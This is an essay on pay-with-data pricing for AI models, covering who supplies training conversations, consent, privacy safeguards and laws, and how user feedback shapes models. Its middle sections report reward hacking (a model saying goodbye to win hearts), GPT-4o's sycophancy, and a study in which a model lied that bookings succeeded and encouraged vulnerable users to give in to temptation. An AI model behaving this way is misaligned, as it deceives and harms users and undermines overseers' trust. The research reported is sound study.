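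Next, engineers select conversations for a particular purpose. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University trained models on conversations from WildChat, the public collection of chats from people who got free access in return for sharing them. The researchers kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback, so a farmer who asks one question every planting season would probably not have qualified.

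His complaint about the price is the most useful part of the exchange because it shows what was wrong with the first answer. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its original answers in response to such complaints, then trained it to favour the rewrites. Complaints and clarifications like his made up 26.5 per cent of users' messages in WildChat, while only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. The researchers scored the answers with a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much people would like an answer. They discarded any rewrite that scored worse than the original, so the complaints behind those rewrites had no effect on the training.

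The last step is to change the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a process in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, the company rates them using a mix of reward signals, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely.

The farmer's words can affect the model differently depending on which part of the exchange the engineers use, and how. If they train the model to predict his messages word by word, it can learn facts, such as the local name of a pest or the price of insecticide in his district, and it can also pick up opinions that many farmers express. If they train it on his complaint or his thanks, he affects what it favours.

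Developers can also use only the farmer's question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta did this with its own users' questions in 2025. Some of the questions used to train the model to be helpful came from real users, but a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgments scored the answers. A farmer whose question was used this way would have helped choose what the model practised on, but would have had no part in judging its answers.

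### How much of the data comes from poorer users

A group can supply much more or much less of the data than its numbers suggest. Its share is

(users × consent rate × use per person × share kept by filters) ÷ (the same product summed over all groups)

Suppose a provider has 600 poorer users and 400 richer ones, and charges those who refuse to let it train on their conversations. As a result, 80 per cent of the poorer users agree to training, but only 20 per cent of the richer ones do. That is 480 poorer users and 80 richer ones. If everyone uses the model equally, poorer users supply 480 ÷ 560, or 85.7 per cent, of the conversations used for training.

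Now suppose that richer users use the model five times as much, perhaps because they have office jobs. Suppose also that the filters keep 30 per cent of poorer users' conversations and 90 per cent of richer users':

| | From poorer users | From richer users | Poorer users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal use, no filtering | 480 | 80 | 85.7% |
| Richer users use five times as much | 480 | 400 | 54.5% |
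| The same, after filtering | 144 | 360 | 28.6% |

Poorer users make up 60 per cent of the users in every row, but in the last row they supply little more than a quarter of the training data. Someone who looked only at who had agreed to training would wrongly conclude that they dominated the data. A filter that favours long, well-spelled conversations in a major language could cause this gap without anyone intending it.

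When a company learns from reactions, the formula must also include the share of messages that people react to. Han and colleagues report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of the model's messages. A group that gives hearts at twice the rate of another counts for twice as much per message.

### Who uses chatbots

ChatGPT now has more than a billion users. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT use grew faster in lower-income countries up to July 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows the same pattern for countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. More than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English.

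But the number of AI users in a country can grow quickly because it started with hardly any. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found that the share of people who use AI rises with national income per head, and that most high-income countries fall between 25 and 45 per cent. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that use of Anthropic's Claude per person also rises with income, and suggests that internet access and the number of office jobs may be part of the reason.

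The gap is closing in some places. David Deming, one of Chatterji's co-authors, told Harvard (2025) that Brazilians had come to use ChatGPT about as much as Americans. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the ranking of countries by messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. None of these countries is among the world's poorest.

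National averages are also a weak guide to individual users' incomes. A ChatGPT user in Lagos may be a well-paid lawyer, and one in Chicago may be out of work. Users' incomes also vary between providers. In a survey of 1,999 American users, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) found that the share earning over $100,000 was 20 percentage points higher among people who mainly used Claude than among those who mainly used Google's Gemini. The same discount could therefore bring one company far more data from poor people than another.

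OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that leading countries use three times as much of the models' reasoning capacity per person as lagging ones. This measure reflects how hard the questions are as well as how many people ask, so it can't directly replace the fivefold difference in the example. Newcomers also use ChatGPT less. OpenAI found that people sent 50 per cent more messages a day six months after joining than when they signed up, so countries with many new users will supply less data per person for a while.

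### What people in poorer countries ask about

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella analysed 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, 55 to 64 per cent of conversations were about personal matters. Work and coursework each made up about a fifth.

*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) compared many more countries by what each user mostly talked about. Users who mainly wanted help with schooling were more common in poorer countries, and those who mainly used AI for leisure were more common in richer ones. The two studies are hard to compare because "personal" covers a lot more than leisure, including health and practical advice.

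If students in poor countries supply a large share of the data, later models may get better at explaining homework in the way those students need. That would benefit the students, but it would affect the models' abilities more than their values. It would also do little for the farmers, whose questions resemble neither homework nor office work.

### Who keeps their conversations out

There is less evidence on who refuses training. Zou, of the company Profound, found that more than 80 per cent of American users were concerned about how companies used their conversations. About 60 per cent did not know whether their main assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

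After adjusting for education, age and other differences, Zou found that people with lower incomes took slightly more steps to protect their privacy, such as using temporary chats or deleting their history. More educated people also took more such steps. The best predictor of taking them was knowing whether the assistant trained on conversations. The survey did not measure use of the training opt-out, but its results do not support the idea that richer people generally do more to protect their data.

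This does not make the consent rates in the example unrealistic, because refusing there costs money, whereas most of the steps Zou counted are free. A data discount gives poorer users a reason to agree more often, which they don't obviously have when refusing is free.

Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. The choices implied that people would pay $2.97 a month to avoid training and $11.20 to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations. No one actually paid, and people might want a different amount to allow training than they would pay to avoid it. Still, if $2.97 is roughly right, a discount of $5 a month on a chatbot subscription would persuade many people who aren't poor to allow training. The estimate for the most concerned users was nearly $7, so those who still refused would disproportionately be people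 who care about privacy.

No AI company appears to have published the income mix of the conversations it trains on. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by country, by age and by whether users have typically masculine or feminine names, but not by income. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, an earlier account of the method, stated that the sample excluded people who had opted out of training. If so, these figures described people whose conversations OpenAI could train on, but did not show which conversations it used. OpenAI presumably knows how many people have opted out in each country. Publishing those numbers would supply one term of the formula without revealing anything about individuals.

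Companies may not know their users' incomes, since most have no reason to ask. They could still report how much of their training data came from discounted or free accounts, broken down by country and language, and how much of that data remained after filtering.

### What happens when a company trains on approval

Han and colleagues, all from Meta, tested how far users' reactions can change a model. They trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's chatbot to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer. Then they trained three versions of a Llama model. All three got the same weight on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), both judged by reward models based on annotators' work, but different weights on predicted hearts:

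| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the version with the most weight on hearts began to say goodbye when users weren't ending the conversation. Engineers call this reward hacking, where a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

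The hearts came disproportionately from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and the gains were largest in role-play and relationship support. A farmer who asks a short question about locusts has little reason to leave a heart. If Meta relied heavily on hearts, he would have almost no influence on what its models favour, even if his questions were in the training data.

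Hearts also worked against safety, because users seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to correct this. They saw their method as a way to learn from users instead of from annotators whose priorities may differ, but the training still used the annotators' standards, with weights Meta chose.

#### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

A model can become sycophantic, which means that it tells people what they want to hear, when users' approval gets too much weight. GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, became noticeably sycophantic with an update that OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

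One cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was probably a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But most of the company's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released it, later called that "the wrong call", and began to restore the old version on 28 April. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because "I don't think we understand all the ways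 it can go wrong."

Users' ratings had helped to change the model's behaviour, but OpenAI reversed the change within days. Its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI treated that document, not the ratings, as the final standard.

#### Manipulation of a small minority

Training a model to win users' approval can teach it to deceive them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models to win approval from simulated users, whose reactions came from other language models. In one setting, a user asked for a booking that the system could not make. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because users who heard about the error gave it worse ratings.

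In another setting, simulated users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and some approved when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged them, while giving everybody else sensible advice.

The usual remedies helped only partly. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful examples from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The experiments involved no real users, and some settings were deliberately easy to exploit, so they show that such behavior is possible but don't measure how common it is.

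They also show a limit of the composition formula. A group that supplies 2 per cent of the data can almost completely determine how a model treats people like them, if the model can distinguish them from other users. The simulated users who approved of bad advice got more of it. Suppose a few desperate farmers thank the app whenever it agrees that one more loan will save the farm. A model trained on their thanks might learn to say this only to desperate farmers, so their influence on the model would harm them.

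### Ratings from people who opted out

Some people who have opted out of training still supply preference data. If they rate a ChatGPT answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Mistral applies a similar rule on every plan, according to *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* A user who gives a thumbs up or down and adds a comment authorises Mistral to use the rating, the user's input and the model's reply.

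There is a reasonable case for these rules. A user who rates an answer is sending the company feedback, which the company can't make much sense of without seeing the answer. Users can also choose not to rate answers, and both companies disclose their rules on their help pages.

However, someone who presses thumbs down because ChatGPT misunderstood a question about her miscarriage probably thinks she is only complaining about the answer, and may not realise she is also handing over a conversation she had chosen to keep out of training. Her consent is doubtful for the same reason as the consent of users who never notice a default setting. If a company uses ratings as a reward signal, the exception for rated conversations also matters more than its small size suggests, because ratings directly affect which answers the model is trained to give.

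### Whose opinions models have reflected

Researchers first studied whose values models reflect by giving the models opinion surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared several models' answers to American survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes. Versions that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback gave answers closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and richer.

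Those models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Similar models leaned towards different groups after the company trained them on its raters' preferences. Supplying a large share of the raw text therefore does not guarantee a group a large influence on the finished model, because later training can shift the model towards other groups.

PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, links each rating of a model's answers to a profile of the person who gave it. About 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers. Different groups ranked the models differently, so a company's choice of raters can affect which model looks best.

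*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 successor from a team led by Meta researchers, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading models. The usual way to collect preferences is to ask people which of a few model answers is best, but the answers are often too alike for people to express what they disagree about. If both answers recommend an insecticide, the farmer can't use his rating to ask for a remedy he can afford. He has to say so in words, and a company has to train on what he says for the model to learn it.

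Even then, one standard for everybody can leave a minority worse off. Jin and colleagues examined a sample of WildChat users and found that 59.8 per cent preferred expert-level answers, while 24.1 per cent preferred answers a beginner could understand. A model trained to suit the majority would often give answers that were too advanced for the rest. Jin and colleagues avoided this by giving the model a short description of each user's preferences, so that it could tailor its answers. Such personalisation makes a group's share of the data less important, although Williams and colleagues showed that a model can also use such information to exploit people.

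### Do poorer contributors gain influence?

A defender of pay-with-data pricing could argue that it is unusually democratic. Richer people have more influence over most institutions, but here the people with the least money may supply most of the data. Companies do learn from users, and Meta's experiment with hearts shows that even a sparse signal can noticeably change a model's manner.

But the defender's argument holds only if poorer users use the model enough, the filters keep their conversations, and engineers train on what those users prefer, not just on what they ask. The contributor tier's terms don't guarantee any of these conditions.

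The evidence mostly supports the view that contributors supply the material while companies' written principles and hired raters set the values. Meta fixed the weights in its experiment, and OpenAI overruled its users' ratings by appealing to its own standards. Users still have some influence, though. Their ratings probably helped to make the April update sycophantic, and OpenAI decided to release it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Companies make the final decision about what their models favour, but they don't always notice the effects of users' signals in time.

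Poorer users' share of the training conversations also grows when richer users opt out. In the last row of the invented example, poorer users supply 28.6 per cent of the conversations. If richer users had agreed to training as often as poorer users did, they would have supplied 1,440 units instead of 360, and the poorer users' share would have been 9.1 per cent. The richer users' withdrawal therefore more than triples the poorer users' share, although poorer users send no extra messages.

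Richer customers don't necessarily lose much influence by keeping their conversations private. A bank that pays for a private service can complain to the provider, ask for changes and threaten to switch to a competitor. Contributors who pay $1.20 a month don't have that leverage.

The loss is more worrying when the people who opt out of training share a particular value. They tend to care most about privacy, and if their preferences are missing from the data, a company may learn too little about how carefully people want a model to treat other people's secrets. Users who can't afford to opt out would then get a model shaped by people who care less about privacy, or who care but need the discount. Whether this happens in practice is an open question. A company could partly correct for it by giving some groups' data more weight or by asking the public directly.

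In all three arguments, people have influence because their data affects a model, which is different from having a say. Governments use census counts of children to plan schools, for example, but the children don't vote on the plans. To have a say, a contributor would need to know what Meta was deciding, be able to object, and get some kind of answer.

Ratings don't show how users think a model should behave, because each rating judges a single answer. A farmer may press thumbs up when the app praises his plan to borrow more. If somebody asked him how the app should treat farmers in debt, he might well say that it should warn them. A company that trains on his rating without asking that question will learn what pleases him, which may be the opposite of what he thinks is right.

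Meta therefore can't fairly count influence as part of what contributors get for their data, because it has not promised them any and they could not check whether they had received it. Farmers could supply most of the conversations in their language and still have nobody to complain to when the next model recommends the same insecticide.

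## Which safeguards repair which fault

No single safeguard can repair everything that may be wrong with pay-with-data pricing. A clearer notice does not help a programmer who understands the terms but can't afford to refuse them. A cheaper private tier might, but it does not help a farmer who has no idea that anyone trains on his messages.

| Safeguard | Fault it can repair | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
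| Affordable tier without training | No acceptable way to refuse | End users who know nothing of the deal |
| Limit on the discount | Pressure to accept | Low incomes |
| Plain notice with a check | Poor understanding | Lack of alternatives |
| Independent review | Risks nobody should be asked to take | An unfair price |
| Excluding conversations and notifying end users | Sharing without the end user's agreement | What similar people reveal |
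| Removing personal details | Exposure of named people | Clues in the remaining text |
| Differential privacy | A model repeating one person's words | Leaks from stored conversations |
| Reweighting, panels and public input | Models that favour some groups' preferences | Defective consent |
| Data trusts and collective bargaining | Weak bargaining power | People outside the group |

### The price of refusing

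The most direct remedy for a lack of alternatives is to sell poor developers the same model at a price they can afford, without training on their data. In the invented figures used to divide the gains, a month's access is worth $8 to the programmer with the farm app, she values the privacy she loses to training at $2, and Meta spends $5 on computing. Any price between $5 and $8 for private access would leave both of them better off than if she went without.

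Meta's main cost would come from richer customers, since it would lose $10.75 a month on each one who moved from the $16.75 standard bill to a $6 private tier. Meta could keep most of them out by limiting each customer's use of that tier, much as it already limits contributors to 100 requests a minute. The farm app would rarely reach such a limit, but a bank's customer service system would.

A regulator could instead limit the discount, for instance to half the standard price. Meta could comply by raising the contributor's bill from $1.20 to $8.38 or by cutting the standard bill from $16.75 to $2.40. The programmer would pay at most $6 as a contributor, so the increase would make her close her app. The cut would give her private access for $2.40, but Meta would lose $2.60 on her computing and far more on its richer customers, so it would probably raise the contributor's bill instead.

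California's privacy regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Discriminatory Practices*, are more flexible. They let a business charge people more for exercising their privacy rights, but only if the difference is reasonably related to the value of their data. A business that cannot estimate that value in good faith, or cannot show this relationship, may not charge more. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the state's Attorney General confirmed that the rule also covers products given away in return for data, and that the company must calculate and disclose what the data is worth.

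The rule is a weak limit because companies can choose how to calculate the data's value. Section 7081 of the California Code of Regulations lets them use their profit from the data, for example, or any other practical and reasonably reliable method. They can also use either the average value of a consumer's data or its marginal value, meaning what one more person's data adds. In the invented example of a million contributors, a discount of $15.55 looks modest compared with the average value of $30, but far too large if the marginal value is close to zero.

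California's rule is more useful for the information it produces. A published estimate of the data's value would help contributors judge whether the price is fair, which they can't do now. But the rule protects only Californians, and a poor person may still be unable to refuse a discount that exactly matches that value.

### What improves understanding

Medical researchers have tested many ways to help people understand what they are agreeing to. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 of them, all from randomised trials. In the pooled results, improved consent forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations and longer discussions by 0.53, while video and other multimedia made no clear difference. The figure for forms is probably too high, since only 41 per cent of the improved forms produced a statistically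 significant gain.

Shortening a consent form may do little to improve understanding. *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* reports on 4,229 people who joined an international HIV trial with either a standard or a concise form. About four fifths of each group understood the purpose of randomisation. Understanding was no better with the concise form, but it was also no worse, which is a good reason to spare people the longer one.

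Video seems to help people who can't easily read. *A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in an area where most residents were subsistence farmers and about half of adults were literate. Researchers randomly assigned 311 people to a spoken explanation by staff or to a video in their own language, with acted scenes and animations. The median comprehension score was 64 per cent with the video and 40 per cent without it. The video also took less time. In later discussions, most people who had seen it said they could leave the trial whenever they liked, whereas most of the others thought leaving early would be morally wrong.

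A recent American trial found no such benefit. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,535 people to receive an 11-page text alone or with one of three videos. In each group, between 84 and 87 per cent of those who consented passed the comprehension test. All the participants could read English and use a smartphone, so they probably understood the text without a video. The programmer's users are probably more like the Gambian farmers.

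The evidence that checking people's understanding improves it is promising but thin. Nishimura and colleagues found only three trials of quizzes or feedback. In the largest, 100 elderly volunteers retook a quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong, and the average score was 89 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in the control group. Some volunteers may just have learned the answers. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a later meta-analysis in which interactive methods seemed to work best, particularly when patients got feedback or had to explain the operation in their own words.

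Asking people whether they have understood is a poor substitute for testing them. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study from 2026, found a discrepancy between how well patients thought they understood and how well they scored on a test. People's memory of a notice is also unreliable. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 79 per cent of people recalled a notice about a chatbot's intent to persuade them, but 29 per cent of those shown no notice said they remembered a label identifying the chatbot as AI.

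The farm app could play a half-minute message in the farmer's language and then ask two questions: "Can Meta use what you say here to train its AI?" and "If you change your mind later, can Meta take your words back out?" A farmer who got one wrong would hear the explanation again. If he still got it wrong, the app would send his conversations to the standard tier. This would take the programmer some work, and the app would probably lose a few impatient users. The strongest objection is that Meta could treat a correct answer as proof that the farmer has no complaint, even though he might understand the terms perfectly and have no other source of advice.

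### Independent review before launch

A review committee could reject risks that no discount should persuade people to take. It couldn't read millions of conversations, but it could decide which kinds to keep out of training, such as accounts of abuse or asylum claims, and test the filters meant to catch them. It could also approve new uses of old conversations, as UK Biobank does with its samples.

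Review would delay launches, and companies might choose lenient reviewers. It has also failed before, when committees approved most of the HIV trials that Public Citizen condemned. A committee should therefore publish its reasons and include people with incomes like the contributors'. No trial seems to have compared AI products launched with and without such review.

### Keeping conversations and names out of training

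The programmer must pay the standard rate for any conversation she wants to keep out of training. If she sends a share *p* of the conversations to the standard tier, her monthly bill is

$1.20 + *p* × $15.55

Protecting a fifth of them would cost her $4.31, more than three times what she pays now. She therefore has a financial reason to decide that very little is sensitive.

Public AI, a chat service run by the American nonprofit Metagov, lets users choose whether to share each chat. Under Metagov's *Terms and Privacy* (2025), users can contribute individual chats to a public dataset, and they can separately let approved researchers analyse their chats without publishing them. Both options are off by default. Metagov is unusually frank about the limits. It warns that a "do not train" label is only a request, that it generally can't retract a chat once it is public, and that users shouldn't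 enter sensitive data because it does not encrypt what it stores. Public AI shows that this kind of choice is technically feasible, but not that a company could afford it, since Metagov is a nonprofit and outside organisations provide the models.

If Meta let contributors exclude conversations at no extra charge, some would exclude everything and keep the discount. Meta could instead let each contributor exclude a limited share for free, such as one conversation in ten. At the invented value of $30 for a month's data, that would cost Meta about $3 per contributor each month.

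Notifying end users repairs a different fault, that the farmers have agreed to nothing. Meta currently leaves this notice to the developer's privacy policy. The terms that ConductAtlas tracks also bar third parties from enforcing them, so a farmer could not use them to hold Meta to its promises about his data. A spoken notice would at least give him the chance to stop using the app or ask for the standard tier, but it would not protect the neighbour whose debts he mentions.

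Removing personal details can protect the neighbour. Meta's promise covers steps to separate the content from the developer's account and access key, but it does not clearly cover the names in a farmer's message. The programmer could remove these names before sending the message, but the model might then give worse advice. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) argues that the effect of hiding details on the quality of the answer depends on what the user wants and on how the details combine. The name of a village is irrelevant to identifying a beetle but essential for advice on when to plant.

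Meta could avoid this problem by using the full message to answer the farmer and removing the details only before training. The farmer would still have to trust Meta with the original. A filter would also miss many clues, such as those that still revealed where most of Zaman and Garimella's Indian and Nigerian donors lived.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Let *D* be a dataset that includes a farmer's conversations and *D′* the same dataset without them. Let *M* be the training process, which includes some randomness, and *S* any set of possible results. The process is differentially private if

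Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. In words, adding or removing one farmer's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*, plus a small allowance *δ*. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a smaller *ε* gives stronger protection but requires more noise, and that *δ* is usually much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

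If *ε* is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the farmer's data makes almost no difference. If *ε* is 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without his conversations would have a one in a million chance of producing a certain sentence about his debts. A model trained with them would have at most about a seven in a million chance, plus *δ*. If *ε* is 7, the factor is almost 1,100, so the guarantee is much weaker.

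To get this guarantee, engineers work out how each example would change the model, shrink any change that is too large, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides whether any particular example was in the training data, but it also hides some of what the model was supposed to learn.

When it came out in September 2025, Google's VaultGemma, the model in which tests detected no memorisation, was the largest open-weight model trained this way from the start. *VaultGemma* reports that the model was less capable than comparable models trained normally. The model's guarantee has an *ε* of at most 2, but it covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole person. An average conversation on the farm app would fill about 11 such sequences. In the worst case, their values of *ε* add up to 22 for the conversation, and the factor exceeds three billion. Actual protection would probably be far better,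 but the guarantee would be worthless. Contributors should therefore ask whether a company's guarantee covers a passage, a conversation or a person.

A similar problem arises when a company reuses the same data. If it trains six models on a farmer's conversations, each with an *ε* of 1, the combined *ε* could reach 6. Meta's permission to train has no end date, so Meta would need to set a limit on the total *ε* for each person and stop training on that person's data when it reached the limit.

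Contributors' conversations are most at risk during fine-tuning, where protecting privacy still has considerable drawbacks. *DP-SelFT* (Wu, 2026) describes a substantial gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning and offers a method that narrows it. *PrivMedChat* (2026) found only a modest loss of quality in a medical chatbot, including when the training used people's preferences. But the private models, unlike the ordinary ones, leaned towards the most common answer. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) names another drawback in its title, hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as fact.

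Differential privacy's tendency to favour common answers is a serious problem for the farmers. It hides unusual records best when the model learns little from them, and a pest name used in only three villages is an unusual record. The guarantee that stops a model from repeating a farmer's words also limits how much the model can learn from him. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what is true of farmers in general. If most of them are in debt, the model can still learn that, because the method is meant to preserve such patterns.

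### Correcting whose preferences count

A company can correct the mix of its training data by giving underrepresented groups more weight. In the invented example, poorer people made up 60 per cent of users but only 28.6 per cent of the training data after filtering. Each of their conversations would have to count 3.75 times to restore their share. The company would need to know roughly which users were poor, perhaps from their country and type of account. Extra weight also makes a model more likely to memorise those conversations, and under differential privacy the company would have to add more noise or accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

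Reweighting cannot recover views that are missing from the data altogether, such as those of people who care strongly about privacy if all of them have refused training. A recruited panel can recover them, because its members can say how a model should behave without sharing their chats. A random sample of 1,000 people would measure support for a rule to within about three percentage points. At the $5 an hour that Karya pays its workers, an hour of the whole sample's time would cost $5,000, which is trivial for Meta. Finding a random sample of poor people in many languages would cost much more.

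Public input can change the principles a company trains its model to follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the rules they favoured. In 2025 OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people from several countries and made some changes to its Model Spec. These exercises let people say how a model should treat farmers in debt, which they cannot do with a thumbs up. But in both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Public input also does not repair the consent of the people whose conversations train the model.

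### Data trusts and collective bargaining

A data trust is an organisation that manages people's rights over their data and has a legal duty to act in their interest. A trust for farmers could refuse Meta's terms on behalf of all its members, negotiate a price or hire an auditor.

A trust could also reduce the harm people do to one another's privacy by sharing similar data. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that processes each person's data before a company sees it, so that the data reveals less about people who have chosen not to share. This processing would be easier for incomes in a table than for conversations.

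Few data trusts have operated on a large scale, so there is little evidence on how well they work. A trust's managers could pursue their own interests, and competition law may stop self-employed developers from agreeing on prices. Trusts could also undercut one another, as London and Zollman expect of communities that compete to host a trial.

### The American model bill

The strictest proposal on price is a model state law published in January 2026 by three American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. According to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026), more than 70 organisations endorsed the model law, and a Vermont legislator had already introduced a version.

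*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would ban training on minors' chats and require adults' explicit agreement before training on theirs. Providers would have to make the request on its own, in every language the chatbot offers, and refusing could take no more steps than agreeing. Accepting general terms of use would not count as agreement. Providers could not charge people more, or give them a worse service, for refusing.

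California allows a price difference that reflects the value of the data, whereas this bill would allow none. The bill would plainly rule out a cheaper chatbot subscription for people who agree to training. Its effect on Meta's contributor tier is less clear, because the bill protects natural persons and many API customers are companies.

The bill might be hard on small developers. Winters and colleagues define a chatbot provider as anyone who makes a chatbot available, which would include the programmer. If she had users in a state that adopted the bill and passed on their messages without asking them, each could sue her for at least $5,000 per violation, more than 26 years of her data discount. A fairer version would make Meta responsible for checking that developers had asked their users.

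### India and other lower-income markets

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous. A company must offer the request in English and 22 Indian languages, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, most of these duties begin in May 2027. The first of the free AI subscriptions that attracted many Indian users will have expired by then.

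"Unconditional" could turn out to be the Act's most important word for pay-with-data pricing. The Act does not settle whether consent is conditional whenever a lower price depends on it. A court might decide that it is, or might equally decide that customers who can buy the standard tier face no condition.

India has also created the role of "consent manager", which resembles part of a data trust. A consent manager is a registered company through which people can give, review and withdraw consent, and it must act in their interest. It could help a farmer keep track of who uses his data, but it has no power to negotiate for more in return for that data.

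Kenya's and Nigeria's data protection laws come closer to addressing the exchange of data for access. They require authorities judging whether consent was free to consider whether a company made a service depend on consent to data use that the service did not need. Answering today's question about locusts does not require training a future model. Indonesia's law makes consent void if the company does not clearly separate the request for consent from other matters. All these rules depend on enforcement, although the Kenyan ruling on iris scans shows that a court can act on them.

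### Do safeguards shut out the people they protect?

Defenders of pay-with-data pricing argue that safeguards will make cheap access more expensive or end it. The single price that the model bill would require shows when they are right. Suppose that a share *s* of customers would pay Meta's standard bill of $16.75 and that everyone else, like the programmer, would pay at most $8. Computing costs $5 for each customer. Leaving data aside, Meta earns an average of *s* × $11.75 per potential customer if it charges $16.75, and $3 if it charges $8. It does better with the lower price only if

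*s* < 3 ÷ 11.75 ≈ 25.5%

If more than about a quarter of its customers are rich, Meta would choose the high price and the programmer would lose access. Training data makes the lower price more attractive. If a fifth of customers allowed training without a discount, and each customer's data was worth $30, the threshold would rise to about 51 per cent. Competition also protects her, as long as a cheap private model such as GPT-5.6 Luna is good enough for the farmers.

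Regional exceptions to training on user data have sometimes preserved free or discounted access and sometimes removed it. Google gave developers in Europe free access without training, so a company can afford to do this at least in some places. Meta requires developers to use the standard tier for end users in the jurisdictions it excludes from the contributor tier, so people there get the protection but lose the discount. In 2024, Meta withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil after the data protection authority stopped it from training on users' personal data. It brought AI tools back later that year, after the authority accepted a plan that gave people notice and a way to object.

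Meta has also argued that people lose out when companies can't use their data. In 2024 its privacy policy director, Stefano Fratta, said that models not trained on Europeans' public posts would fail to understand their languages and cultures, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. This is a real concern for languages with little text online. It justifies seeking data in those languages, which a company can do by paying speakers for recordings, but it does not justify charging poor people more for keeping their conversations private.

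The objection is therefore strong against an outright ban on price differences but much weaker against requiring companies to offer a cheap private tier with limited use, because they could still charge large customers more.

### The strongest package for the farm app

Suppose the programmer adopts the spoken notice and a quarter of the farmers refuse training. A filter also catches sensitive details in 15 per cent of the other farmers' conversations and keeps those out. That leaves 63.75 per cent of conversations available for training. The results depend heavily on what the rest cost her. These figures assume that her privacy loss and the value of the data both fall in proportion:

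| | Now | Safeguards at present prices | Safeguards with a $6 private tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer's monthly bill | $1.20 | $6.84 | $2.94 |
| Programmer's gain | $4.80 | −$0.11 | $3.79 |
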